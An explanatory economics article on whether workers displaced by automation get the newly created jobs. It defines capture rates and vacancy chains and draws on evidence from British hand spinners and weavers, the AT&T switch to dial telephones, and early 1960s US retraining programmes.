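# Whether displaced workers get the jobs that automation creates

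## What it means for displaced workers to get the new jobs

When machines or software take over paid work, some people lose their jobs. New jobs usually appear as well, often in trades that hardly existed before. Whether the people who lost the old jobs get the new ones is a separate question and harder to measure. Labour economists call someone a displaced worker if they lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished the position. The new jobs may go to displaced workers or to entrants, who are people that come into the field afterwards, such as school leavers, immigrants and workers from other trades.

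James Mill, John Stuart Mill and other economists held, according to Karl Marx, that machinery which displaces workers also frees enough capital to employ those same workers. Marx attacked this view in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital* (1867). He imagined a carpet manufacturer who replaces 50 of his 100 workers with £1,500 of machinery. Part of the money that used to pay the carpet-makers now pays mechanics to build the machines, which does not compensate the carpet-makers. Marx accepted that machinery could raise employment in other industries, but he wrote that every industry attracts each year "a new stream of men" who fill its vacancies, while the displaced "for the most part starve and perish". He gave no figures for how many starved. He counted 94,145 people in five new industries (gas, telegraphy, photography, steam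 navigation and railways) in the 1861 census, but that count, like much later research, does not show where the people in the new jobs came from.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Economists now often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines may come to do more cheaply than people. Acemoglu and Restrepo set out a widely used version of this model in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In what they call the displacement effect, when an insurance office starts using software to calculate premiums, the clerks who calculated them have less to do, and a smaller share of the office's income goes to wages. If the software also makes insurance much cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the office may need extra people to sell policies and settle claims. But if the software is only slightly better than the clerks, prices hardly change and nothing makes up for the lost hours. So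 in this model automation always lowers labour's share of income, and it can lower the demand for labour even while it raises productivity.

New tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose the office begins to employ people to judge flood risk, which at that point they do better than any machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both labour's share and the demand for labour. Using US industry data, they attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

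Reinstatement restores demand for labour in general, but it does not direct the new task to the clerk who lost the old one, and there is some reason to expect that it will go to someone else. *New Frontiers*, by Autor, Chin and colleagues, compared the texts of patents with descriptions of what workers do and of what they produce. Inventions that improved an occupation's output led to new job titles, but inventions that took over its tasks did not. From 1940 to 1980 the new titles were concentrated in middle-paid factory and clerical work. Since 1980 they have been mainly in well-paid professions, with a smaller cluster in low-paid services. The same research estimates that most current US employment is in specialties introduced since 1940, which is probably too high because it infers employment from lists of titles. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues,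 2026) used workers' own job descriptions instead and found about one worker in five in titles introduced since 1970, where the older method implied one in three.

### Counting people instead of jobs

Total employment can rise even when many displaced workers end up without jobs. Suppose automation removes 1,000 jobs in a town, and employers create 1,250 others over the next few years. Of the 1,000 displaced workers, 100 take newly created jobs, 450 fill existing vacancies, 200 retire and 250 are out of work. If the town's remaining jobs stay as full as they were, employment has risen by 250, although 450 of the displaced workers have no job.

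The capture rate is the share of displaced workers who end up in newly created jobs, here 100 of 1,000 workers, or 10%. The capture share is the share of newly created jobs that displaced workers hold, here 100 of 1,250 jobs, or 8%.

The capture rate is the share of displaced workers who get the new jobs, and the capture share is the share of new jobs that go to displaced workers. Both are needed to tell whether there are too few jobs or the jobs are going to other people. In the town described, 1,000 workers were displaced and 1,250 jobs were created, but other people got 92% of those jobs. The capture rate was therefore 10% and the capture share 8%. (The capture share could not have exceeded 80%, since 1,000 people cannot fill 1,250 jobs.) If the town had gained only 100 jobs and displaced workers had taken them all, the capture rate would still be 10%, but the capture share would be 100%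 and the problem would be too few jobs. Neither ratio measures pay, and a displaced manager who now stacks shelves in a new warehouse counts as a success in both.

Studies differ in whether they count newly created jobs or new work, meaning job titles that did not exist in an earlier official list of occupations. The nursing posts at a new hospital are newly created jobs but not new work, because nursing is an old occupation.

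### Vacancy chains

The 450 people who took existing vacancies are hard to classify because it matters why those vacancies opened. If local workers left all 450 posts to take newly created jobs, the new jobs helped 550 of the 1,000 displaced workers, 100 directly and 450 indirectly. If the previous holders instead retired or moved away for unrelated reasons, the vacancies would have opened anyway, and the new jobs helped only 100. The capture rate is 10% in both cases.

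In a vacancy chain, one worker moves to a new job, another takes the post left behind, and so on until someone joins who leaves no local post empty. These reposted jobs make up a large part of the openings that any job seeker sees. In a survey of German employers used by Schoefer and Mercan (2019) in *Jobs and Matches*, about 56% said their latest opening was to replace someone who had left, and only about 35% said it was to add a permanent post. One should therefore expect a low capture rate even in a town where displaced workers are doing well.

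Hardly anyone has traced real chains of this sort. A researcher can follow a chain of house moves by knocking on doors, but most American jobs have no address, and official data follow workers and not posts. Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson (2004), in *What Are Jobs Worth?*, simulated the chains instead. They sorted jobs into five wage levels, measured who fills vacancies at each level in a US household survey from 1987 to 1993, and assumed that the odds depend only on the wage level of the vacancy. Most people hired into new jobs, they note, already have one. A new job at the middle level opens 2.7 vacancies on average, counting itself. Multiplying their chain lengths by their hiring shares gives the likely end of each chain:

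| Wage level of the new job | Vacancies in the chain | Ends with an unemployed person | Ends with someone outside the labour force | Ends with someone from another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 3.5 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle | 2.7 | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| Lowest | 1.5 | 38% | 47% | 16% |

Well-paid new jobs set off the longest chains of job moves, but those chains are the least likely to reach a local unemployed person. If new work has shifted towards the professions, fewer chains may therefore reach one. However, the figures are old, and "unemployed" includes many people who were not displaced from a job. A newcomer from another state may also leave a vacancy there, so the chain can continue without appearing in the figures.

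The economist Robert Hall raised a more basic objection, which Schoefer and Mercan quote. As long as the unemployment rate is steady, every move from unemployment into work must be matched by a move from work into unemployment, so the chain has not ended. Schoefer and Mercan answer that reposted vacancies can raise total employment as long as employers do not respond by creating fewer new jobs. They reviewed 15 studies and found little such crowding out in the short run. This makes indirect gains plausible, but it does not show whether they go to displaced workers or to other job seekers.

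Displaced workers can fare very differently even when total employment holds up. They may move straight into the new jobs, which would produce a high capture rate. They may benefit indirectly by taking older kinds of jobs that others have left, in which case the capture rate is low but their earnings recover. Or new entrants to the labour force may take the new jobs while displaced workers move into worse-paid work, unemployment or early retirement. The labour force then adjusts mainly because one generation replaces another. An occupation can even shrink with almost no displacement if employers stop recruiting and wait for existing workers to retire. The invented town has some of each, and most real places probably do too.

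### What surveys, employer records and censuses can show

Some of the evidence comes from retrospective surveys, such as the US Displaced Worker Survey, which began in 1984. Only workers can say why a job ended, whether they are looking for another, and what the next job involves. Farber (2015), in *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath*, considers the survey well suited to measuring short-run employment and the weekly pay of people who found work again. But people forget job losses. Evans and Leighton (1995), in *Retrospective Bias in the Displaced Worker Surveys*, estimated that the survey, which then asked about the previous five years, missed about a third of displaced workers, and that some groups forgot more than others. The line between quitting and losing a job is also blurred. Farber points out that an employer who wants fewer staff can freeze wages and wait for people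 to leave. Workers who leave for this reason may never describe themselves as displaced.

Tax and employer records do not depend on memory, and they follow the same person for years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used quarterly earnings for 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. The records did not show why workers left, so they studied people who left firms whose employment had fallen by at least 30%. The records also omitted occupation. A researcher could see that a former steelworker had a new employer, but not what the work was or whether the job was newly created, which must be known to calculate a capture rate. About a quarter of the long-serving leavers had no later earnings in the records. They might have been unemployed, self-employed or living in another state. Jacobson and colleagues left them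 out, and estimated that including them would have raised the measured losses by about 15 percentage points.

Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin (2017), in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, matched the two sources for the same people. Of workers who left during a mass layoff, only 55% gave trouble at the firm as their reason. Many of the others had probably seen the layoff coming, since Flaaen and colleagues estimated, by comparison with workers who left stable firms, that the contraction had caused about 85% of the departures during mass layoffs. A larger problem is that 72% of all the departures that workers attributed to trouble at the firm happened outside a mass layoff, so the usual method misses them. This makes the method poorly suited to studying automation, since an employer may abolish positions a few at a time while the firm as a whole keeps its size or grows.

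Linked censuses go further back and do record occupations. Researchers match people across censuses by details such as name and birthplace. Autor and colleagues (2026) could follow about 35% of American workers from 1940 to 1950. The workers they matched seem to have been better placed than average, since those in new work earned about 5% more than others in the same occupation, compared with about 3% in the full data. And because the census is taken only every ten years, researchers cannot use it to distinguish a worker who lost a job in 1943 from one who quit for a better one.

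### Comparison groups and selection

Suppose a displaced worker earns a little less than before. The loss may be much larger than it looks, because pay would have risen had the job lasted. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, similar workers who were not displaced, to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Jacobson and colleagues took workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 and compared their average pay in 1986 with their average for 1974 to 1979. It had fallen by $2,108 a year, in 1987 dollars. Over the same period the pay of workers who stayed with one employer had risen by $3,095. The earnings loss is the difference between the two changes:

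−$2,108 − $3,095 = −$5,203

The calculation assumes that the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel without the job loss. An event study helps check this assumption by plotting the gap between the groups for each year before and after the event. In Pennsylvania the gap was steady until a year or two before the job loss, which supports the comparison. It then widened, jumped, narrowed a little and settled at a larger size than before. By 1981 the displaced workers had already fallen $2,138 behind, as overtime dwindled and temporary layoffs began. A study that used 1981 as its starting point would have missed that part of the loss.

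Selection distorts comparisons when the people who train, move or find work already differed from those who did not. Training programmes are the classic case, because people often sign up after their pay has dropped, and it then recovers partly by itself. Economists call the drop Ashenfelter's dip, and *Labour by Design* (2022) explains how it can make a course look effective when the trainees are only returning to their usual earnings.

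Selection can also make a useful programme look harmful. In a 1986 paper, the economist Robert LaLonde studied a US programme that offered supported work and training to people with very poor prospects and chose participants by lottery. Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers, he found that the programme raised men's yearly earnings by $886. He then replaced the losers with men from two national surveys and applied the statistical corrections of the day. Many of the resulting estimates were large and negative. The men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, while the participants had earned about $3,000, and the corrections could not account for such a large difference. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) re-examines LaLonde's test and shows that newer methods largely agree with one another when they compare only people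 who overlap on such measures. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right, because the same data mostly failed a placebo test, which looks for an "effect" on earnings from before the programme began.

A capture rate also needs a comparison group. Few workers of any kind move from old work into new, so the invented town's 10% may not be low. Of the Americans in older job titles in 1940 whom Autor and colleagues found employed again in 1950, 7.2% had moved into titles introduced since 1930, and most of these workers had presumably not been laid off. If 10% of similar workers in the town who kept their jobs also later moved into newly created ones, then displacement did not reduce workers' chances of getting the new jobs, though it may have harmed them in other ways.

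## Hand workers and telephone operators, 1780 to 1940

Around 1770, spinning wool, cotton and flax into yarn at home probably employed more people in Britain than any other work outside farming. By the 1830s factories had taken it over completely. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, the economic historian Ben Schneider calls this the largest case of technological unemployment yet studied. He estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, had worked as hand spinners. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. In an earlier paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, he estimated that hand spinning had employed up to 20% of all women and children.

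### Hand spinners

A woman could spin when there was no farm work and stop at harvest. Few spinners had a single employer, and no official listed them, so nobody can trace what happened to individual spinners after the machines arrived. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s. It took 2,000 hours on the mule, a spinning machine of 1780, and 300 hours on the power-assisted mules of about 1795. Machines for wool and flax came later.

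Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider gathered more than 200 written sources that mention whether women in a particular place could find work. The agricultural writer Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, found plenty of work for women, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief received replies from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Work was seasonal in 19% of the parishes, some of them also counted in the 34%. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770 only one of them had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40% had spinning. In 1834 half reported little or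 irregular work, and none reported any spinning.

The replies describe places rather than individual workers. A cotton spinner who was 25 in 1775 would have been 84 in 1834, so in cotton districts the replies are about her daughters and granddaughters. Rural work was also scarce for other reasons, including the threshing machines that farm labourers smashed in the Swing riots of 1830. Still, respondents in a number of parishes named the loss of spinning as a cause without being asked about it. The evidence shows that paid work for women became scarce in many places and that the end of hand spinning was an important reason, but it is not good enough to estimate an unemployment rate, and Schneider does not offer one.

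At the 1851 census, men and boys held more than half of the jobs in the new textile factories. (Men also came to dominate work on the spinning mule, although spinning had been women's work.) These jobs employed less than 1% of Britain's population of about 21 million, so women and girls can have held at most about 100,000 of them. Even if former hand spinners had filled all of those, which is impossible so long after they were displaced, the capture rate would have been below 15%. The census figures that Schneider gives do not separate girls from women, so we cannot tell from them how far the factories preferred the young.

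J. L. and Barbara Hammond were more optimistic, writing in 1919 that labour displaced by spinning machines was "soon absorbed by an expansion of trade", mainly in weaving. Cheap yarn created a great deal of work for handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home. The trade was easy to learn and needed little money to enter, and Acemoglu and Johnson accept that many former spinners took it up. But Britain had only about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers at their peak, about a third of the number of hand spinners in 1770, and many of them had never been spinners. Wool and linen weaving may have taken in others. Where people lived helps reconcile the two accounts. Cotton weaving was concentrated in Lancashire, where a displaced spinner could move to a loom, but spinners had lived all over the country, and most had no such trade nearby.

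### Handloom weavers

Machines then spread to weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson collect the available figures for cotton, most of them from parliamentary inquiries and from wage series that G. H. Wood compiled in 1910. Pay is in old pence a week (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Handloom weavers' weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Power-loom weavers in factories | few | 11,000 |
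| All cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Factory workers' weekly pay | 121d | 124d |

Acemoglu and Johnson, using a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen, estimate that weavers' real earnings fell by more than half over these 14 years, to about a quarter of their level in the trade's best years before 1800. Weekly pay was down to 75d by 1830. Between 200,000 and 250,000 people still worked as handloom weavers in the early 1830s.

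Hardly any of these people were displaced workers in the modern sense. They worked at home for piece rates, and nobody dismissed them. Merchants paid less and less for each length of cloth, and weavers worked longer hours to make up for it. A survey that asked people about job loss would have missed most of the damage.

The power loom cannot fully explain the fall in handloom weavers' pay before 1820. Britain had only about 14,150 power looms in that year, and in the first decade of the century they were hardly faster than handlooms. They became up to seven and a half times as fast in the mid-1820s, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000. Between 1806 and 1820, 56,000 more people joined the handloom trade, and this crowding probably caused some of the early fall in pay. Weaving is therefore a less clear example of automation than it usually appears in books about technology and work.

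Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers stayed mainly because they had few other places to go. They also give some weight to the historian David Landes's view that weavers were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline. The table supports their main explanation. Cotton factories added 36,000 jobs of all kinds between 1806 and 1820, in an industry with 240,000 handloom weavers. Even if former handloom weavers had filled every power-loom job in 1820, those jobs would have employed fewer than one in twenty of them.

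Age seems to have mattered too, though the evidence is a few remarks by observers and not a count. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reprints part of an official's 1840 report, which described ageing weavers with failing sight whose children had married and gone. They lived on what they could earn at a loom "which they cannot leave till they leave the world and the trade together". Where a weaver worked also mattered. Some mills in the West of England had sheds of handlooms, and according to the same book, these mills apparently kept their hand weavers on when they brought in power looms. Weavers who worked in cottages had no such employer to move them to power looms.

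All of these figures are rough. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* loosely estimates that between half and three quarters of handloom weavers had too little work or none in the depression of 1825 to 1827. Earnings varied a great deal from one weaver to another, and much of the testimony comes from inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, so they had a reason to make their position sound as bad as possible. But the Hammonds found the same decline in accounts by people who had no sympathy for the weavers, so the general picture is hard to doubt. Nobody can find out how many weavers eventually got factory jobs, or what became of those who did not.

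### The change to dial telephones

Researchers can answer much more of this for American telephone operators. In the early 1900s, a caller asked an operator for a number, and the operator connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920, about 2% of all working women in the United States did this job, as did about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. Most worked for AT&T, then the country's largest employer, which did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Operators earned about as much as typists, and former operators remembered the work as exhausting but better than a factory job.

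A mechanical switch did the same job without the operator. Each turn of the dial on a caller's telephone sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors until the circuit was complete. The technology dated from the 1890s, but AT&T at first thought it too expensive and not good enough. The Richmond Fed adds that managers valued the flexibility of human operators. AT&T reconsidered as its network grew, because each new subscriber had to be connectable to all the existing ones, and switchboards in large cities could no longer keep up. From 1917 its engineers recommended mechanical switching for large cities, where they expected to need up to 80% fewer operators. Mechanical switching served 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

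*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used this change to study both incumbents and entrants. An exchange needed two or three years of preparation, but the switch itself took a few minutes. Similar places switched at very different times. Among the manufacturing towns of Massachusetts, Lawrence switched in December 1924, Worcester in June 1930, and Lowell, only ten miles from Lawrence, in March 1939. The outcomes of women in towns that had not yet switched can therefore show what would have happened without the dial.

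AT&T's regional companies made these decisions, and no complete list of dates survives. Feigenbaum and Gross found one internal document from 1937 and then searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers had to tell readers when to start dialling. They concentrated on 2,846 cities that had at most 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had changed to dial by 1940. Larger cities changed one exchange at a time, so it is hard to say when their operators lost their jobs.

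The cities that changed to dial service tended to be larger and richer than the others, so Feigenbaum and Gross allow for different trends in cities of different sizes. They find that young women's employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the change. Operator jobs had been growing somewhat faster in the cities that were about to change, as one would expect if AT&T installed the dial where its switchboards were overloaded.

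### Finding the same women ten years later

Linking censuses by name works badly for young women of the period because most of them changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay in *The Great Gatsby*, whom a researcher would not find under that name in the 1930 census because she had become Daisy Buchanan.

To solve this, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the website FamilySearch, where amateur genealogists attach census entries and marriage records to their ancestors. If someone had attached both the 1920 and the 1930 census entries to the same woman, the researchers could follow her even if she had married in between. They linked 16,253 of their 96,183 operators from 1920 and 11,220 of their 61,110 from 1930 to the next census, or about one in six.

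Women whose descendants care about genealogy are unlikely to be typical. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to link, and checked that women in cities with the dial were no more or less likely to be linked than others. The check is more important here, because if childless women are missing equally from both groups of cities, the comparison can still be right for the women it covers, though it may not hold for the missing ones.

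For about three quarters of the operators, they also found a comparison group of working women from the same neighbourhood who were within five years of the same age and matched on race, their own and their parents' country of birth, marital status, and whether they had children. These operators had an average of 4.7 such neighbours each. The estimated effect of the dial is the gap between operators and their neighbours in cities that changed to dial during the decade, minus the same gap in cities that did not. A local slump that hit all working women equally would therefore not affect the estimate.

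### What happened to the operators

In cities without dial service, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be telephone operators ten years later. In cities that switched to dial, the gap was about 8 points smaller. The effect is modest because most operators would have left within ten years anyway, usually to marry. The dial displaced about a third of the roughly one in four who would have stayed.

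Few displaced operators found similar work. Operators in cities with the dial were only 1 percentage point more likely to have a different job in the telephone industry, and hardly any more likely to run a switchboard for a hotel, hospital or other business. The new equipment created jobs for technicians, but nearly all of these went to men, so almost none went to former operators.

The effects depended heavily on age. Among operators over 25, the dial reduced the chance of still being an operator by 12 to 14 percentage points and the chance of having any paid work by about 7 points. So for every two women in this group who lost a long career at the switchboard, roughly one had no paid work at the next census. Younger operators were also somewhat less likely to be working, but most of those estimates are too imprecise to rely on. There is weak evidence that older single operators became more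 likely to marry and that operators moved away from cities with the dial.

Operators who still worked ten years later were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation than they would otherwise have been. About 22% of all the working women in the sample had made such a move. The effect was largest, at 12 to 19 points, for women who had been between 21 and 25. Older women seem to have been more likely to stop working, and women in their early twenties more likely to take lower-paid work.

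How much worse is easy to misread. Feigenbaum and Gross give each occupation a score, which is the median earnings of all women in that occupation in 1940. They write that the scores of operators exposed to the dial fell by 5% while those of their peers rose by 8%, which sounds like a difference of 13%. Their regression results are milder. In cities without the dial, former operators who were still working had scores about 8% above those of their neighbours (0.076 to 0.080 in logarithms). The effect of the dial was −0.056. Subtracting it leaves

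0.080 − 0.056 = 0.024

so operators in cities with the dial still ended up about 2% above their neighbours. They had lost around 70% of the advantage that the job would have given them, but they had not fallen below other working women of the same age and background. This is a real loss, of between 5% and 6%, and less than half of what the sentence in the article suggests.

The score records the usual pay in an occupation, not what a particular woman earned, so a former operator who became a badly paid typist counts as an ordinary typist. It also covers only women who were still working, so if those with the worst prospects had given up work, the real losses were larger than the score shows.

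Evidence from closer to the event is more limited but more detailed. In 1933 Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, published a survey of 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs to dial telephones. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's summary, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them within a year, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found work in other industries: 10 in shops, 8 in offices, 7 at private switchboards, 4 in factories, and the rest as waitresses, nurses or beauticians. The remaining 27, about a third, had no job listed. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find the operators jobs.

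Best had no comparison group, and we cannot tell how many of the 27 wanted a job. Her survey does record spells of unemployment that a ten-yearly census misses. It also gives the closest figure to a capture rate for this case, which is the 8 of the 78 (about 10%) who had gone into office work, the fastest-growing field for young women. Nobody recorded whether those eight jobs were new or had been vacated by someone else.

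### The women who came afterwards

Feigenbaum and Gross then used an event study to examine what happened to young women who reached working age after the dial arrived. They studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T had mainly recruited. In cities that switched to dial, the number of operators in this group fell at once by 50% to 80% and did not recover. High turnover had made operating a common first job, so the switch removed a possible first job for perhaps 10% to 15% of the women in the generations most affected.

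Yet about the same share of young women worked as before. The estimated change was +0.03 percentage points, and there was no sign that more of them stayed at school or married instead. Among those who worked, the dial changed what they did:

| Change in the share of working young women, in percentage points | Aged 16 to 20 | Aged 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
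| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Only the figures for operators and restaurant workers, and the one for secretaries aged 21 to 25, are clearly different from zero. The older women moved about equally into secretarial work, which paid as well as the switchboard, and restaurant work, which paid less. The teenagers went mostly into restaurants, and the average score of their occupations fell by about 2%. So the next generation also lost out, though less than the incumbents did.

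The finding that employment held up is less certain than it sounds. Operators had been only a small share of young women, most of whom did not work, and the dial removed jobs equal to 0.66% of all the young women in a city. If none of those jobs had been replaced, total employment would have fallen by 0.66 points. The estimate for total employment has a standard error of 0.43 points, so a fall of that size is about 1.6 standard errors from the estimate, just inside the usual margin of error. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge this. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes it more likely that other jobs replaced the lost ones, because that growth is hard to explain otherwise.

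Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had never employed a typist, stenographer or secretary before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Neither the task nor the occupation was new, but the combination was, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in these years. Counting such combinations as new work is a looser standard than counting only titles missing from an earlier official list, since the same combination might have existed for years in the next town. Restaurant work did not follow this pattern of growth.

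Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers created these jobs because young women had become easier to hire. They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations. Telephone service did not become cheaper, since companies usually raised their rates after installing the dial, and the dial saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Young white women did not take a larger share of secretarial or restaurant jobs, so they do not seem to have pushed out other groups. Electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not become more common at the same time, as they might have if the dial had merely arrived along with electricity and cars. The evidence on wages is weaker. If women had simply crowded into other occupations, pay there should have fallen. The data show no clear fall, but the census did not record wages until 1940, and the estimates are too imprecise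 to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

### Turnover, marriage and the Depression

The telephone operators' case is the best historical evidence on how the same machine affects existing workers and new entrants, but several features made the change unusually easy for a labour market to absorb.

According to AT&T's internal memos, up to 40% of operators left each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff two years before a change to dial would lose 64% of its workforce without dismissing anyone. With three years' notice it would lose 78%, nearly the whole reduction that AT&T's engineers expected. This exaggerates what was possible, because recent recruits probably left much faster than women with ten years' service, and the exchange needed a full staff until the last night. Still, many of the jobs that disappeared were ones that someone was about to leave.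 The women who had meant to stay were a minority, so an average over all operators shows little of what happened to them.

The occupation also kept growing elsewhere. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, and still had 153,000 in 1940. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, the number of operators at AT&T itself did not peak until the late 1940s, at more than 350,000. A displaced operator could sometimes move to an exchange that still used switchboards, as some of the women in Best's survey did. The biggest change was in who held the job. Women aged 16 to 25 made up 69% of the industry's operators in 1920 and 28% in 1940. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls, needed experience and went to older women. Much of the adjustment thus came from hiring fewer beginners.

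Marriage makes the results harder to apply to other workers. Ten years later, most women in the sample were not in paid work, whether or not their exchange had been automated, and about 70% of the single women had married. Some employers would not hire married women. Young operators therefore commonly left work, and a husband's wage could cover the lost income. A 45-year-old man supporting a family would not have had that option, nor would a single 40-year-old woman who had made a career as an operator.

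In the cities where the first years of the Depression were most severe, young women's employment did fall after the dial arrived, and the deeper the local slump, the more it fell. Their employment also held up less well in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men. Replacement jobs depended on whether other businesses could and would hire young women. In much of the country they did, because office work was expanding quickly. About 20% of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did in 1950.

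Finally, the switch to dial telephones was a small shock compared with the loss of hand spinning. It eliminated about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, one city at a time over more than twenty years, while spinning had employed up to a fifth of all women and children. A town's shops, offices and restaurants could hire the few dozen women a year who would otherwise have become operators. Around 1800, most English villages had no comparable jobs for women who could no longer sell their yarn, and in many villages women were still short of work in 1834.

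## The automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s and the first retraining programmes

In the 1950s Americans began to use the word "automation" for machines that controlled themselves, and soon for almost anything that eliminated jobs. Unemployment was 3.9% in 1947 and 5.7% in 1960, according to *MDTA*, Kremen's 1974 history for the Department of Labor. After two recessions in the 1950s, production recovered but unemployment stayed above its earlier level. By early 1961, 5.4 million people were out of work. The head of the Illinois labour department blamed automation for most of his state's unemployment, but Time's *The Automation Jobless* noted that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the recession.

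Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Some thought the unemployed lacked the skills for the available jobs or lived too far from them. Others thought there was too little spending in the economy, so employers had no reason to hire. Retraining could be the main remedy only if the first group was right.

Walter Buckingham, an industrial management professor who testified to Congress, said that the worker displaced by automation was usually not fired but was "the one who is not hired". Telephone companies had cut many operator jobs in this way. A programme limited to people who have lost their jobs does not help these workers. Kremen reports government studies which found that, when a new process arrived, employers in many industries would sooner teach it to young people than to their older staff. Between 1953 and 1956, at least half of the older unemployed were out of work for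 six months or more, compared with a third of the younger.

### The Armour automation fund

In 1959 the meatpacking company Armour, which had just closed six plants and dismissed about 5,000 people, agreed with its two main unions to set up a $500,000 "automation fund". A committee would use the money to study displacement and try out remedies. The fund came to $100 per dismissed worker, enough for little more than studies and experiments. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, points out that automation had hardly reached meatpacking at the time. Armour was closing old plants because it had too many. The case is therefore better evidence about retraining displaced workers than about automation.

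When Armour closed its plant in Oklahoma City, the company and the unions offered retraining to 431 of the displaced workers. Arnold Weber, a professor of industrial relations who ran another of the committee's projects, in Fort Worth, reported what followed. The figures come from Weber, in *How to Retrain the Unemployed*:

| | Workers | Share of those offered retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Offered retraining | 431 | 100% |
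| Applied | 170 | 39% |
| Judged likely to benefit | 60 | 14% |

Weber does not say how many of the 60 found work that used their training. Even if all of them did, the project would have moved only about one worker in seven into a new trade. The courses included typing, upholstery, welding, meat-cutting and cake-decorating, all old occupations, so hardly any of these jobs could have counted as new work.

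Few workers applied, probably in part because of the cost. The committee paid the first $60 of a course and half of the rest, up to a total of $150. A worker therefore paid $90 for a $240 course, and the full amount of any cost above $240. Weber thought people were also more willing to enrol when they could expect a job at the end. General Electric let its dismissed workers choose either a lump sum or retraining on almost full pay, and nearly all of the roughly 1,700 affected by August 1961 took the lump sum.

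The state employment service advised the more than 100 rejected applicants to look for work as labourers. Some had worked for Armour for up to 20 years. Weber doubted that upholstery or cake-decorating required such strict selection.

A project in Bridgeport, Connecticut, shows how strict selection could make a programme look successful. There were 2,143 possible candidates for its five-week machine-shop course. Many were not interested, and officials rejected more than 750 after tests and interviews. They admitted 143. When Weber wrote, 57 had finished the course and 53 of those had jobs with local firms. That is 93% of those who finished, but about 2.5% of the original candidates. Government observers called the project a success. But people who did well in tests and interviews might have found work without the course, and Weber reports no comparison group that would show whether they did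 better because of it.

The Armour committee concluded that collective bargaining alone could not solve the problem. The economist Clark Kerr, who would soon chair one of its meetings, argued in Time that the public should share the costs of automation because it gained from better products and lower prices.

### The Acts of 1961 and 1962

Congress had twice passed bills to help places with persistently high unemployment, such as coal towns, but President Eisenhower vetoed both. President Kennedy signed a third, the Area Redevelopment Act, in May 1961. It mainly offered loans and other help to businesses that would bring jobs to these areas. It also paid for training and gave trainees an allowance for up to 16 weeks. In the first year of training, officials approved courses for 1,500 machine-tool operators, 600 car mechanics and 2,000 clerical and sales workers, among others.

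The Manpower Development and Training Act of March 1962 extended federal retraining to the whole country. LaLonde (2003), in *Employment and Training Programs*, describes its intended trainees as laid-off workers who were unlikely to find a full-time job without retraining. Most allowances went to heads of households who had worked for at least three years. The allowances could last 52 weeks at first and 104 weeks from 1965. Men typically trained as machine-shop workers, mechanics or welders, and women as clerks.

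More than a third of the early trainees had been unemployed for over six months, so the programme did reach people in serious difficulty. But it seems to have reached the better placed among them. Weber estimated that 75% of the long-term unemployed had not finished high school and that about 40% were over 45. Under the 1961 Act, by contrast, 87% of trainees had at least nine years of schooling, and the first 4,500 trainees under the 1962 Act were similarly young and well educated. (Nine years was still short of a high school diploma, so the two measures of schooling are not quite comparable.)

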